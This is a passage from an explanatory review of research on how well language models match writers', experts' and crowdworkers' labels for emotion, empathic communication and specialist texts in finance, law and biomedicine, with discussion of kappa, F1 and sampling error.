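Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, found better support for a model's labels. People had written essays after reading news stories about suffering and rated their own sympathy, tenderness and similar feelings from 1 to 7. A large model rated the same feelings from the essays. Where the two ratings were far apart, the researchers replaced the writer's with the large model's, then trained a small model on the mixture. This small model predicted other writers' unaltered ratings better than one trained on the original ratings did. Some of the replaced ratings were therefore probably careless, a known problem when paid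 online participants fill in questionnaires. This is stronger evidence than a vote because the final standard was still the writers' own ratings.

### How close strangers get to the writer

A more direct test is to have people label their own posts, then score both readers and models against those labels. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, using the 28 GoEmotions labels. Three readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race also labelled each post, as did three who differed from the writer in at least two of these. The similar readers reached a macro-F1 of 0.32 and the others 0.28. Five models from 2024, taken together, reached 0.40.

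The models did better because they found more of the writers' emotions, with a recall of 0.50 against 0.29 for the similar readers. Precision was 0.38 for both. The scoring may have put the human readers at a disadvantage. An emotion counted only if most of a group chose it, and people agree with each other less than models do, so more of the readers' choices would have been excluded. Some posts also gave models and readers few clues about the writer's emotions. One introduced a pet dove by name and species, and the owner had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

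In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (September 2026), Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger published a larger test with 7,200 posts that combined text and pictures. Each writer recalled an event that had caused one of six emotions, supplied the post they had written about it, and labelled the emotion the post expressed. Three readers tried to identify that emotion for each of 1,440 posts. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on the writers' labels for the remaining posts.

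| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One reader with another reader | 0.57 |
| One reader with the author | 0.47 |
| Majority of three readers with the author | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot, with the author | 0.49 |
| Small fine-tuned model with the author | 0.51 |
| Small fine-tuned model, given the author's account of the event in place of the post's text | 0.60 |

Readers agreed with each other more than with the writer. For joy, F1 was 0.82 between readers but 0.58 between a reader and the writer. Taking a majority vote among readers barely helped, because voting only removes mistakes that readers don't share. Much of the readers' error came from misjudging what had happened. Bagdon and colleagues had both writers and readers describe the event behind each post, and the readers' descriptions were more like one another's than like the writer's. Readers' F1 was 0.61 on the quarter of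 posts where their descriptions were closest to the writer's, and 0.34 on the quarter where they were furthest from it. In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the writer expressed also differed from the one they had felt, and both readers and the fine-tuned model did much worse on these.

The two small models matched the writers' labels about as well as human readers did, which is a good result for their size. But when the fine-tuned model got a fuller account of the event, its score rose by nine points, so part of the shortfall came from information missing from the posts. A larger model could not recover all of that information from the posts alone.

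The results for speech are similar. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), people were recorded talking for about two minutes and then rated how pleasant (valence) and how excited (arousal) they felt. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, rated the transcripts. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no relation, its agreement with the speakers was 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal. Human observers scored 0.35 on valence and showed no agreement with the speakers on arousal. The model's agreement on valence rose to 0.8 for the recordings it had classified as most personally important to the speaker. People checked only a tenth of those classifications, so the model may partly have selected the transcripts that were easiest for it to rate.

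### Matching the label to the claim

Readers' labels are the right standard when the question is how a text will come across. A company that wants to know whether customers will find its message rude doesn't need to know what the employee who wrote it felt. A model that agrees with readers as well as they agree with each other can predict customers' reactions, even if both misread the employee's feelings.

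A hospital that sorts messages by urgency needs its experts' labels. The staff define what "distressed" means, so a patient who has never seen their codebook cannot judge whether a message meets the definition. A model that matches these labels has shown that it can apply professional categories. The experts who judged EXPRESS had no shared codebook for choosing between two words, and Shu and colleagues suggest that more discussion and a better codebook might have raised their agreement.

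Only the writer's label can test a claim that a model knows what somebody felt. That label still needs care, because nobody else can verify it and people may answer carelessly or hold something back. Timing can also matter. In a second set of recordings, actors rated their own emotions after watching themselves on video, and their ratings of valence agreed with observers' at 0.78. People who watch recordings of themselves are partly judging them as an observer would. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay probably explains much of the agreement, though the acting may also have made the emotions easier to see.

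Shu and colleagues also point out that matching a writer's label is an unusual task, because people rarely have to name a stranger's feeling from a single written passage. A friend or therapist would ask questions first. In all of these tests, the model had to answer without asking the writer anything.

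## Can models judge empathy as trained experts do?

When someone describes a bad day at work, a friend might ask what happened, say that it sounds exhausting, or suggest looking for another job. Researchers who study supportive conversation rate such replies for empathy, and some now have models do the rating. Rating empathy takes more than naming an emotion, because the rater has to judge how a reply affects the person receiving it.

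Kumar and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of models with specialists on this task. They released it in 2025 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026. They studied empathic communication, which means acknowledging somebody's feelings and responding in a way that makes the person feel understood. They deliberately left out empathy as a personal trait.

### Two hundred conversations and 21 questions

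The study took 50 conversations from each of four collections. In every conversation, one party describes a personal difficulty and a human tries to help. Each collection has its own questions and rating scale.

| Collection | Conversations | Questions | Scale | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats between crowdworkers | 3 | 1 to 5 | Did the replies show an understanding of the person's feelings? |
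| EPITOME | Reddit posts on mental health, with one reply each | 3 | none, weak or strong | "Does the response make an attempt to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings?" |
| Perceived Empathy | Accounts of a personal problem, with one written reply each | 9 | 1 to 7 | Would the reply make the person feel understood? |
| Lend an Ear | Live chats about trouble at work | 6 | 1 to 5 | "To what extent did the supporter dismiss their partner's emotions?" |

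The three experts co-wrote the study. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They read a brief overview of each collection and then rated the conversations independently. Between one and 11 crowdworkers had rated each conversation, and the study used the average of their ratings. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the main results are for Gemini.

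Gemini got more guidance than the experts did. Its prompt opened with a guide to empathic listening, built around seven short exchanges. In one, a person who feels drained has given up yoga, and the supporter says that people sometimes need to push themselves. The guide calls this unsolicited advice and recommends first asking whether the person wants ideas. The prompt then gave three examples from the same collection with experts' scores, followed by the conversation and the question. This was not a zero-shot test, and some of Gemini's agreement with the experts may reflect how fully the prompt spelled out their standards.

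### Where Gemini matched the experts

The main measure was weighted kappa. The table shows eight of the 21 questions.

| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with the experts' median | Crowd with the experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
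| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Showing empathy overall | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Comparing Gemini with the experts' median rating favours the model, so its median of 0.60 does not show that it was better than they were. It was, however, reliable on roughly the same questions as the experts. The typical pair of experts reached a kappa of at least 0.60 on nine questions, and Gemini did so on eight of those. It did so on only five of the other 12. Across all 21 questions, the correlation between how well the experts agreed with each other and how well Gemini agreed with them was 0.67. For the crowd, the correlation was 0.17.

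The paper reports the crowd's typical agreement with the experts' median rating as 0.33 in the results but 0.20 in the discussion. The typical value across the separate figures for the 21 questions is 0.33.

Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Gemini's ratings usually fell in between. Kumar and colleagues suspect that untrained raters give a supporter credit for meaning well, whereas the experts rated the words. Where the experts judged a Lend an Ear reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker found it validating or understanding in 48% of the conversations. No two experts disagreed in this way. The EPITOME crowdworkers did not reach the experts' level after an hour of training, even on the simple question of whether a reply explored the other person's feelings.

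Gemini did best at judging whether a supporter encouraged elaboration, because supporters who want to hear more ask questions, which appear in the transcript. It did worst at judging whether a supporter dismissed emotions, which can happen without a harsh word. In one chat the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts marked this as dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everybody goes through. Four crowdworkers variously read the line as validating, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissive.

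Kumar and colleagues argue that raters agree less when they have to guess at a speaker's intentions, which a transcript cannot show. That explains some of the difficulty, but the experts still reached 0.49 on dismissal, so they were picking up something that Gemini mostly missed. In the paper's supplement, all three models scored between 0.05 and 0.14 on this question, whether the prompt gave them worked examples or told them to reason step by step. Anyone using a model to monitor a companion chatbot would presumably care more about dismissive replies than about most of the other 20 questions.

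The supplement also gives lower figures for Gemini on most other questions, perhaps because they come from a different run or version. Gemini's median in the supplement is 0.53, compared with 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o with the same type of instruction. "Near-expert" fairly describes Gemini and Claude but is generous for GPT-4o.

The 21 questions also overlap, so they aren't 21 separate tests. Nine come from Perceived Empathy, and for eight of those nine, a rater's other answers predict more than 90% of the variation. A rater who thinks a reply would make a person feel validated nearly always thinks it would make them feel affirmed. The median over all 21 questions therefore gives a lot of weight to what may be one broad impression of the reply.

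### Why F1 misleads on rating scales

Kumar and colleagues also scored Gemini as many researchers would have, by treating the experts' median as the right answer and calculating F1. They did this to show what goes wrong when the categories are points on a scale.

Say an expert gives five replies the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The model ranks the replies exactly as the expert does and is always one point more generous. Because it never gives the identical rating, its F1 is 0 for every category. Weighted kappa compares *D*, the average squared gap between the ratings, with *D*ₑ, the gap expected if the model's ratings were shuffled among the replies:

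κ = 1 − *D* / *D*ₑ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.80

F1 also depends on how many points the scale has. Random guessing gets about a third of the answers right with three categories and about a seventh with seven. Experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three-point questions and 32.0 on the seven-point questions of Perceived Empathy. But experts agreed more on Perceived Empathy, with a weighted kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.46 on EPITOME, so F1 alone would give a misleading comparison.

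Researchers often avoid this problem by using a cut-off to turn the scale into a yes-or-no answer, but the score then depends on the cut-off. In the example of the five replies, counting ratings of 2 or more as "yes" gives an F1 of 0.89, while a cut-off of 5 gives 0.67 and a cut-off of 6 gives 0. The study's real data vary about as much. When it compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make somebody feel accepted, the F1 was 16.4 out of 100 on the full scale and ranged from 45 to 94.7 with a cut-off.

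A cut-off can also make moderate agreement look perfect. If nearly all ratings are above 1, a cut-off between 1 and 2 puts nearly all of them on the same side. Every Perceived Empathy question reached an F1 of 100 at some cut-off, even though most kappas were between 0.4 and 0.6. A researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing the scores can therefore greatly change the reported agreement.

Weighted kappa becomes unstable when a rating is rare, and with 50 conversations per collection, a few unusual replies can change it a lot. It also falls when one rater is more generous or stricter overall, even if both rank the replies in the same order.

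### The people who asked for support

The people who had described their problems also rated the replies on six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, which covered how far each reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, seen and cared for. Their ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd's and 0.11 with the experts'. This is a serious objection, because raters had to predict how the person would feel. On a literal reading, the person who told the story knows the answer, and the crowdworkers came closer to it than the experts did. Gemini's kappa with the experts on these six questions ranged from 0.45 to 0.63, so its ratings were probably far from the support-seekers' too.

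Kumar and colleagues reply that politeness may have inflated both sets of ratings. The support-seekers mostly chose 5, 6 or 7, and crowdworkers were also generous, so the two groups' ratings may be similar even if they noticed different things in a response.

The way kappa is calculated supports only half of this. If the seekers and the crowd had given high ratings to everything, the gap between them would have been about what chance predicts, and kappa would have been near 0. Their kappa of 0.33 means that they tended, loosely, to favour the same replies. But inflated ratings could well have lowered the experts' kappa of 0.11. In the five-reply example, if the model had rated each reply two points above the expert instead of one, kappa would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.50 with the order of the replies unchanged. A rank correlation ignores how generous a rater is, so it would show how much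 of the experts' low kappa comes from strictness and how much from valuing different replies.

Another argument for the experts holds even if the ratings are not inflated, because a reply can feel good and still be poor support. Matthew Groh, one of the study's authors, warns in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) about "over-validation", in which a chatbot tells people that they did everything right or treats their feelings as facts. A person who receives such a reply may rate it highly. On this view, the experts judge whether a reply follows good practice, while the seeker's rating measures something else. However, the Perceived Empathy questions, as worded, are about the seeker's feelings.

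### Newer models and other experts

All the replies in the original study came from people, although the method is proposed largely for monitoring chatbots. Other researchers have already adopted it. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate 237 conversations with an exercise-coaching chatbot, with the instruction from Kumar and colleagues' study.

In the closest repeat with a newer model, *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rate the same human-written replies in the 50 Lend an Ear conversations, turn by turn. Its average weighted kappa with the experts was 0.58, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 between pairs of experts. It reached 0.76 on unsolicited advice and 0.54 on encouraging elaboration, but dismissing emotions was again a weak point, at 0.35. That is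 about double Gemini's figure, but the improvement may not come from the model, because rating single turns is a different task from rating whole conversations.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested models as judges of a chatbot's replies. GPT-5.6 Luna answered nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two newer models, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the replies on nine behaviours, grouped as soothing (comfort and reassurance), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the poster's account of events, for example that a sister was being selfish). Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies, and 94 members of the public rated the pool these came from.

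| Raters compared (weighted kappa) | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Public average with the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| The two models with each other | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

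The models came closer to the trained raters than the public did on all three groups. They seem to outperform the trained raters on endorsing, but Chi and colleagues warn against concluding this because the models were again compared with an average. With only 60 replies, the trained raters' true agreement on endorsing could also be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

The public's ratings somewhat support the experts' side of the argument about support-seekers. Both trained raters marked 30 instances of endorsing, and a majority of the public raters noticed 18 of them. The public raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. People can evidently find a reply helpful without noticing what it does. However, these raters were reading about somebody else's problem, so the study does not show how the writers of the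 posts would have reacted.

The last row of the table calls for some caution. On endorsing, the two models agreed with each other far more than the two trained people did, but models can agree because they share a tendency. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Three coders with two years of counselling training rated how firmly a counsellor's reply kept to the goal of the session. Their average kappa was 0.13, while two automatic judges reached 0.73. The judges were consistent, but it is hard to tell whether they were right, because the trained coders could not apply the scale consistently.

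The most favourable result comes from a study that used experts from another profession. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had a senior eye doctor and a trainee rate 640 chatbot answers to patients' questions. On empathy, a panel of models agreed with the senior doctor at a kappa of 0.79 and with the trainee at 0.74, while the two doctors agreed with each other at 0.65. Answers scored 1 if they were dismissive, 2 if they were neutral and respectful, and 3 if they explicitly acknowledged the patient's feelings. Much of the judgement therefore depended on whether an answer contained a certain kind of sentence, and Gemini had also done well on that sort of question.

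A review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, includes less favourable evidence. In one study it covers, five open models matched medical experts' labels for 99% of answers when judging grammar but only 49% when judging empathy. The models date from around 2024, and raw accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agreed with each other.

### Beyond English

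The evidence in other languages is more limited, and neither of the two main studies used experts in empathy. In *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026), three models rated chatbot replies to people in crisis, in English and Ukrainian, and one native Ukrainian speaker rated 300 of them. The models' average empathy ratings had a correlation of only 0.198 with the human's, and the models were more lenient. Because there was only one human rater, it is unclear how much of the mismatch reflects that person's taste.

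*EmplifAI* (2026) found a similar leniency in Japanese medical conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a perfect 5 to replies from an OpenAI model that contained nothing false or rude and offered constructive solutions. Crowdworkers, who looked for emotional validation, rated the same replies quite differently. The guide in the English study warned against polite replies full of solutions, and Gemini may have needed a similar warning. In both languages, the human raters judged machine-written text, so the language may not be the only cause.

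### Judging empathy and having it

According to Groh, the models succeed because they have seen many attempts to make somebody feel heard and have learned the "grammar and idioms of empathic expression". If that is right, a model that rates replies well has learned to apply a specialist's categories to new conversations, which is a real skill and the one the test measures. But a rater, whether a person or a model, can give a supporter 5 out of 5 for validating emotions without caring about the person in distress.

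A reply's text doesn't reliably show what its writer feels. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, describes a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but systematically fail to express it. Experts and a good model would give such a person's reply a low rating, and they could give a chatbot's reply a high one even if the chatbot had no feelings.

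A model that judges empathy well will not necessarily give good support either. Zhan and colleagues compared human supporters with three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, by tagging what each reply did, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating a feeling. Human supporters repeated a move in their next reply 27% of the time, while the models did so 50% to 56% of the time. Each reply might be rated well on its own, but users were less willing to return to the most repetitive conversations.

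## How well do models label text that only a specialist can judge?

Most adults have some sense of whether a reply is kind, even if trained raters judge it better. Far fewer can tell what a contract clause commits a company to, or whether a central banker is hinting at higher interest rates. Tseng and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on such specialist texts, using 200 from each of five datasets. They gave each model the codebook, told it that it was an expert in the field, and counted how often its label matched the gold label.

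| Dataset | What the model labels | Labels | One rule from the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD (finance) | The relation between two marked names in a sentence from a financial document | 22 | If one company belongs to the other, choose "subsidiary" |
| FOMC (finance) | A sentence from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve | 3 | If unemployment falls, choose "hawkish" |
| CUAD (law) | A clause from a commercial contract | 32 | If a buyer must get any better terms given to others, choose "most favored nation" |
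| FoDS (law) | A paragraph from a court decision | 7 | If the court announces and carries out its resolution, choose "decree" |
| CODA-19 (biomedicine) | Part of the abstract of a coronavirus paper | 5 | If it states what the researchers want to learn, choose "purpose" |

FOMC stands for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. *LabelFusion-TS* (Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser, 2026) quotes a December 2017 sentence from the FOMC dataset, which reports that many officials expected a tightening labour market to push up inflation. Its gold label is "hawkish", under a rule that covers sentences in which the Fed expects high inflation.

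### What the models scored

| Accuracy, % | CUAD | CODA-19 | FOMC | REFinD | FoDS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.5 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 47.0 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 43.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 74.0 | 68.5 | 67.5 | 44.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.5 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 | 47.0 | 68.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 87.0 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 46.5 | 72.0 |
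| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86.5 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 46.5 | 72.9 |

Accuracy depended much more on the dataset than on the model. All six models did well on contract clauses, although that task has the most labels, but all six matched the experts on fewer than half of the court paragraphs. They still did better on court paragraphs than random guessing among the seven labels, which would match the experts about 14% of the time, but no model did much better than the others.

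Telling the four ordinary models to think step by step lowered accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered each model's average by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Having GPT-4o criticise and revise its own answer lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points, while taking a majority vote over five of its answers raised it by 0.7. The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their averages were three to nine points higher than those of the ordinary models.

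Tseng and colleagues also had three models discuss their answers, as human annotators do. Each model labelled the text and gave its reasons. If the labels differed, each model was given the others' reasons and labelled the text again, for up to two rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Accuracy rose on all five datasets, and the discussion beat a simple vote on the models' first answers. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when another model had the right one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did change theirs, though not reliably from wrong to right. The models ended in near-perfect agreement on every dataset, including the court decisions, where each had started out right less than half the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were correct.

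Both techniques gave different results in an earlier version of the study, *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's average from 67.8% to 68.7%, and a discussion among three ordinary models did not beat GPT-4o alone. That version used six datasets, most of them with 367 to 508 items.

### How much 200 texts can show

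Some of these differences are small enough to be luck. A sample of 200 texts will contain slightly more or fewer hard ones than the full dataset, and the score moves accordingly. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

A model that scores 70% on 200 texts could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 76%. On 1,000 texts, the margin shrinks to about three points either way.

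GPT-4o scored 79.3% on 508 CODA-19 items in the 2024 version of the study and 74.0% on 200 items in the 2025 version. Claude 3 Opus also scored two points lower on the smaller sample, and Gemini 1.5 Pro four points lower, so that sample probably contained somewhat harder texts. The difference between the two samples is larger than nearly all the effects of step-by-step reasoning.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they label the same texts, because the texts that both get right or both get wrong can be ignored. On REFinD, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 5.5 points, or 11 sentences. Tseng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.135 for this gap, using a test for paired answers. That value corresponds to 45 sentences that only one model labelled correctly, 28 by Claude and 17 by GPT-4o. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 13.5% of the time.

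Tseng and colleagues ran 20 comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models and found two with p-values below 0.05, when one would be expected by chance. They concluded that reasoning models offered no substantial advantage.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. A test on 200 texts can easily miss a real difference of five points. Each reasoning model was also compared with whichever ordinary model did best on that dataset, and the best of four scores tends to be partly lucky. Against GPT-4o alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ahead on all five datasets and labelled 51 more of the 1,000 texts correctly. If the two models disagreed about as often on the other datasets as they did on REFinD, equally good models would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand tries.

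Pooling test cases also made a difference in accuracy detectable in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which compared a rule-based system with three leading models on nine tasks from LegalBench, the legal benchmark that includes FoDS. One task had only 25 test cases, too few to detect a difference of less than about 20 points. Across all 949 cases, the rule-based system was significantly more accurate than each of the three models.

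### Do the models lack knowledge, or is the problem in the labels?

Sampling error cannot explain a score of 45% on court decisions. Tseng and colleagues suggest that models may misread specialised codebooks and texts because they do not understand the field well enough, which would also explain why extra reasoning helped so little. Evidence that experts do much better on the same texts would support this, but the study did not measure expert performance. The 2024 version reported that GPT-4o scored 32.2 points below human experts, but that figure is 100 minus the model's accuracy of 67.8%, which assumes that a second expert would reproduce every gold label.

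CODA-19 allows a better comparison. When Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020) created the dataset, a doctor with a genetics PhD and a computer scientist labeled the same 129 abstracts, split into short segments. The two agreed on 85.0% of segments (kappa 0.788), which is practically the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 84.5%. They agreed much less on segments that state a study's purpose (F1 0.54), partly because the "background" label also covers high-level research questions.

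Non-specialists did nearly as well on this dataset. A majority vote of crowdworkers matched the doctor on 82.2% of segments, so the task hardly requires a biomedical expert. Tseng and colleagues describe their 200 CODA-19 items as abstracts labelled by biomedical experts, but the dataset has only 129 of those. They may have counted segments instead. Segments from one abstract resemble each other, so 200 of them would carry less information than 200 separate texts, and the true margin of error would be wider.

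### Central bank sentences

The FOMC dataset gives more support to the idea that models fall short. Shah, Paturi and Chava (2023), in *Trillion Dollar Words*, report that their two annotators, who had taken finance courses, agreed on 90.7% of sentences. No model in the test by Tseng and colleagues got above 74%. However, the annotators settled disagreements by consulting the codebook and added missing cases to it as they went, so they had practice with its rules that a model reading it once lacks.

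Some of those rules require economic knowledge, but their reasoning is standard. For instance, a rising dollar counts as dovish because it makes imports cheaper and so holds down inflation. Others are harder to defend. The codebook labels an increase in bank reserves hawkish, yet the Fed usually adds reserves when it wants to make money easier to borrow. The rule makes sense if it refers to the reserves that banks are *required* to hold, but the codebook doesn't specify this. A model could therefore lose marks for labeling text according to how the Fed works.

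Under another rule, a focus on "maximum employment" and "price stability" is a sign that a sentence is dovish. Those words also appear in the Fed's standard statement of its legal mandate, which Schlee and colleagues found in 76 documents. The Committee repeats that statement whatever it plans to do with interest rates, so the statement can't signal a change in them.

Individual labels can also be doubtful. In one sentence from the dataset, a speaker looks back at 1970s inflation and complains of having "one observation and many competing theories". The gold label is "hawkish", although the remark is about economic history and the codebook uses "neutral" for sentences not directly related to the policy stance. In *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model answered "neutral" under eight different prompts and was marked wrong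 each time. It answered "hawkish" only with a prompt that the researchers had tuned on labelled examples.

If the labels followed consistent conventions, a model trained on enough of them should learn those conventions. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned several models on about 1,500 of the sentences, and the best reached a weighted F1 of 0.72, no better than the reasoning models working from the written codebook. Unfamiliar conventions are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and much of the difficulty may come from reading sentences in isolation.

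Kanganis and Keith (2025) tried to deal with this problem in *Op-Fed* by giving models the preceding discussion along with each sentence. The sentences come from verbatim transcripts of the Committee's meetings, where a speaker may say only "I would go with 'B' also". Kanganis and Keith estimated that the speaker's stance can't be judged without surrounding text in 65% of sentences. They also criticise the older dataset for labels that infer too much from single sentences, such as labelling the remark that inflation "remains muted" as dovish. In *Op-Fed*, three economics undergraduates labelled whether each speaker was for or against tighter policy.

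Even so, the models did badly. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the majority label on 61% of 159 sentences and GPT-5 on 47%, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 59%. Each student matched the majority on 79% to 89%. The students' figures are somewhat inflated because each student's own vote counted towards the majority. Their agreement with one another was also moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55, but it is hard to explain a gap of 18 points or more by ambiguity alone. Among the tests of specialist text discussed here, this is the clearest case of models doing worse than people with some training who labelled the same texts.

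### Contracts, courts and laboratories

The two legal datasets show why a large label set need not be the hardest. Many contract clauses contain words that identify their type. A clause about insurance, for example, will usually mention insurance. Where types overlap, the codebook requires the single most appropriate one. A clause that grants a perpetual, non-transferable licence fits the definitions of "license grant", "irrevocable or perpetual license" and "non-transferable license", and a model that picks the wrong one has not necessarily misunderstood the contract.

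Court paragraphs are more likely to serve several functions at once. A judge might write, "The notice came after the deadline, so the claim fails and we affirm." This sentence applies a rule to the facts ("analysis"), answers the legal question ("conclusion") and disposes of the case ("decree"). Tseng and colleagues describe the lawyers' job as reviewing a decision and naming the function of each section, but they gave the models one paragraph at a time. If the lawyers saw the rest of the decision, they had clues that the models lacked. Nobody measured how often two lawyers would agree on these paragraphs, many of which may have no single clear function.

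Agreement between human annotators can vary widely across tasks, even with careful preparation. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid professional annotators to label 1,500 items for each of seven tasks, with five people per item. They revised the guidelines after a trial round to remove ambiguities. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84 for sorting billing cases into 31 categories but only 0.39 for a medical privacy question with two possible answers.

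Even carefully curated scientific labels may depend on who curated them. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) used models to label bioassays, which are laboratory tests of what a substance does to cells or molecules, and compared the results with ChEMBL, a large public database. A second database had labels for 29 of the cases where the models' consensus contradicted ChEMBL, and it agreed with the models in 17 of them. A test that used ChEMBL as its only gold standard would have counted all 17 as model errors. These cases don't prove ChEMBL wrong, because the second database may have used its categories differently.

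### Why passing an examination is different

Models of this generation did well on professional examinations, and Tseng and colleagues asked whether that skill would carry over to labelling. It may carry over less than expected, for reasons that have little to do with how much law or economics a model has learned.

Examiners write questions to have one defensible answer and can discard any that prove unclear, whereas judges do not write paragraphs to fit one of seven labels. Exams also test knowledge that a whole profession shares and textbooks repeat, so a model has probably seen it in training, sometimes along with the exam questions themselves. But a rule that counts the word "reaffirmed" as a sign of neutrality may exist only in one project's codebook. Including the codebook in the prompt gives the model the rule, but does not show how the annotators applied it to awkward cases.

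Professional exams and tests against expert labels also set different standards for success. Candidates can pass many professional exams with roughly 70% of the marks. A model that matches 70% of expert labels usually counts as a failure, even though a newly qualified lawyer might match no more of them.

Even exam material is harder for models when they have to label it. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a model was given reference answers and marked written answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect. Its agreement with medical experts had a kappa of 0.649. That is good agreement, but the errors matter if the model is replacing an examiner.

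Performance can also vary widely within a single profession. *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on Ukrainian court documents. The leading models scored over 96% on the easiest task and 74% to 84% when they had to distinguish between procedurally similar types of document. When they had to infer the hidden outcome of a case from the rest of the text, their macro-F1 was between 23% and 41%. Nemotron Super 3 achieved the highest accuracy on this last task mostly by answering "granted", which was right in 61% of cases, but it identified no "guilty" verdicts.

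### What has changed in 2026

The FOMC dataset has the longest record of tests, and the scores have risen less than one might expect since 2023.

| System | Published | Guidance | Test sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | One line per label | about 480 | 0.59 (weighted F1) |
| RoBERTa-large | 2023 | Fine-tuned on labelled sentences | about 480 | 0.72 (weighted F1) |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | Full codebook | 200 | 69% (accuracy) |
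| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 2025 | Full codebook | 200 | 74% (accuracy) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | Same instruction as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 418 | 0.64 (weighted F1) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | A definition of each label | 1,000 | 66% (accuracy) |
| Jev | 2026 | A definition of each label | 1,000 | 73% (accuracy) |

The rows use different samples and measures, so gaps of a few points between them mean little. The figures for GPT-6 Luna and Jev come from Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), *Decision Models for Financial NLP*. Both systems are cheap and neither received the full codebook, so the table doesn't show how well a flagship model of late 2026 would do if given all the rules.

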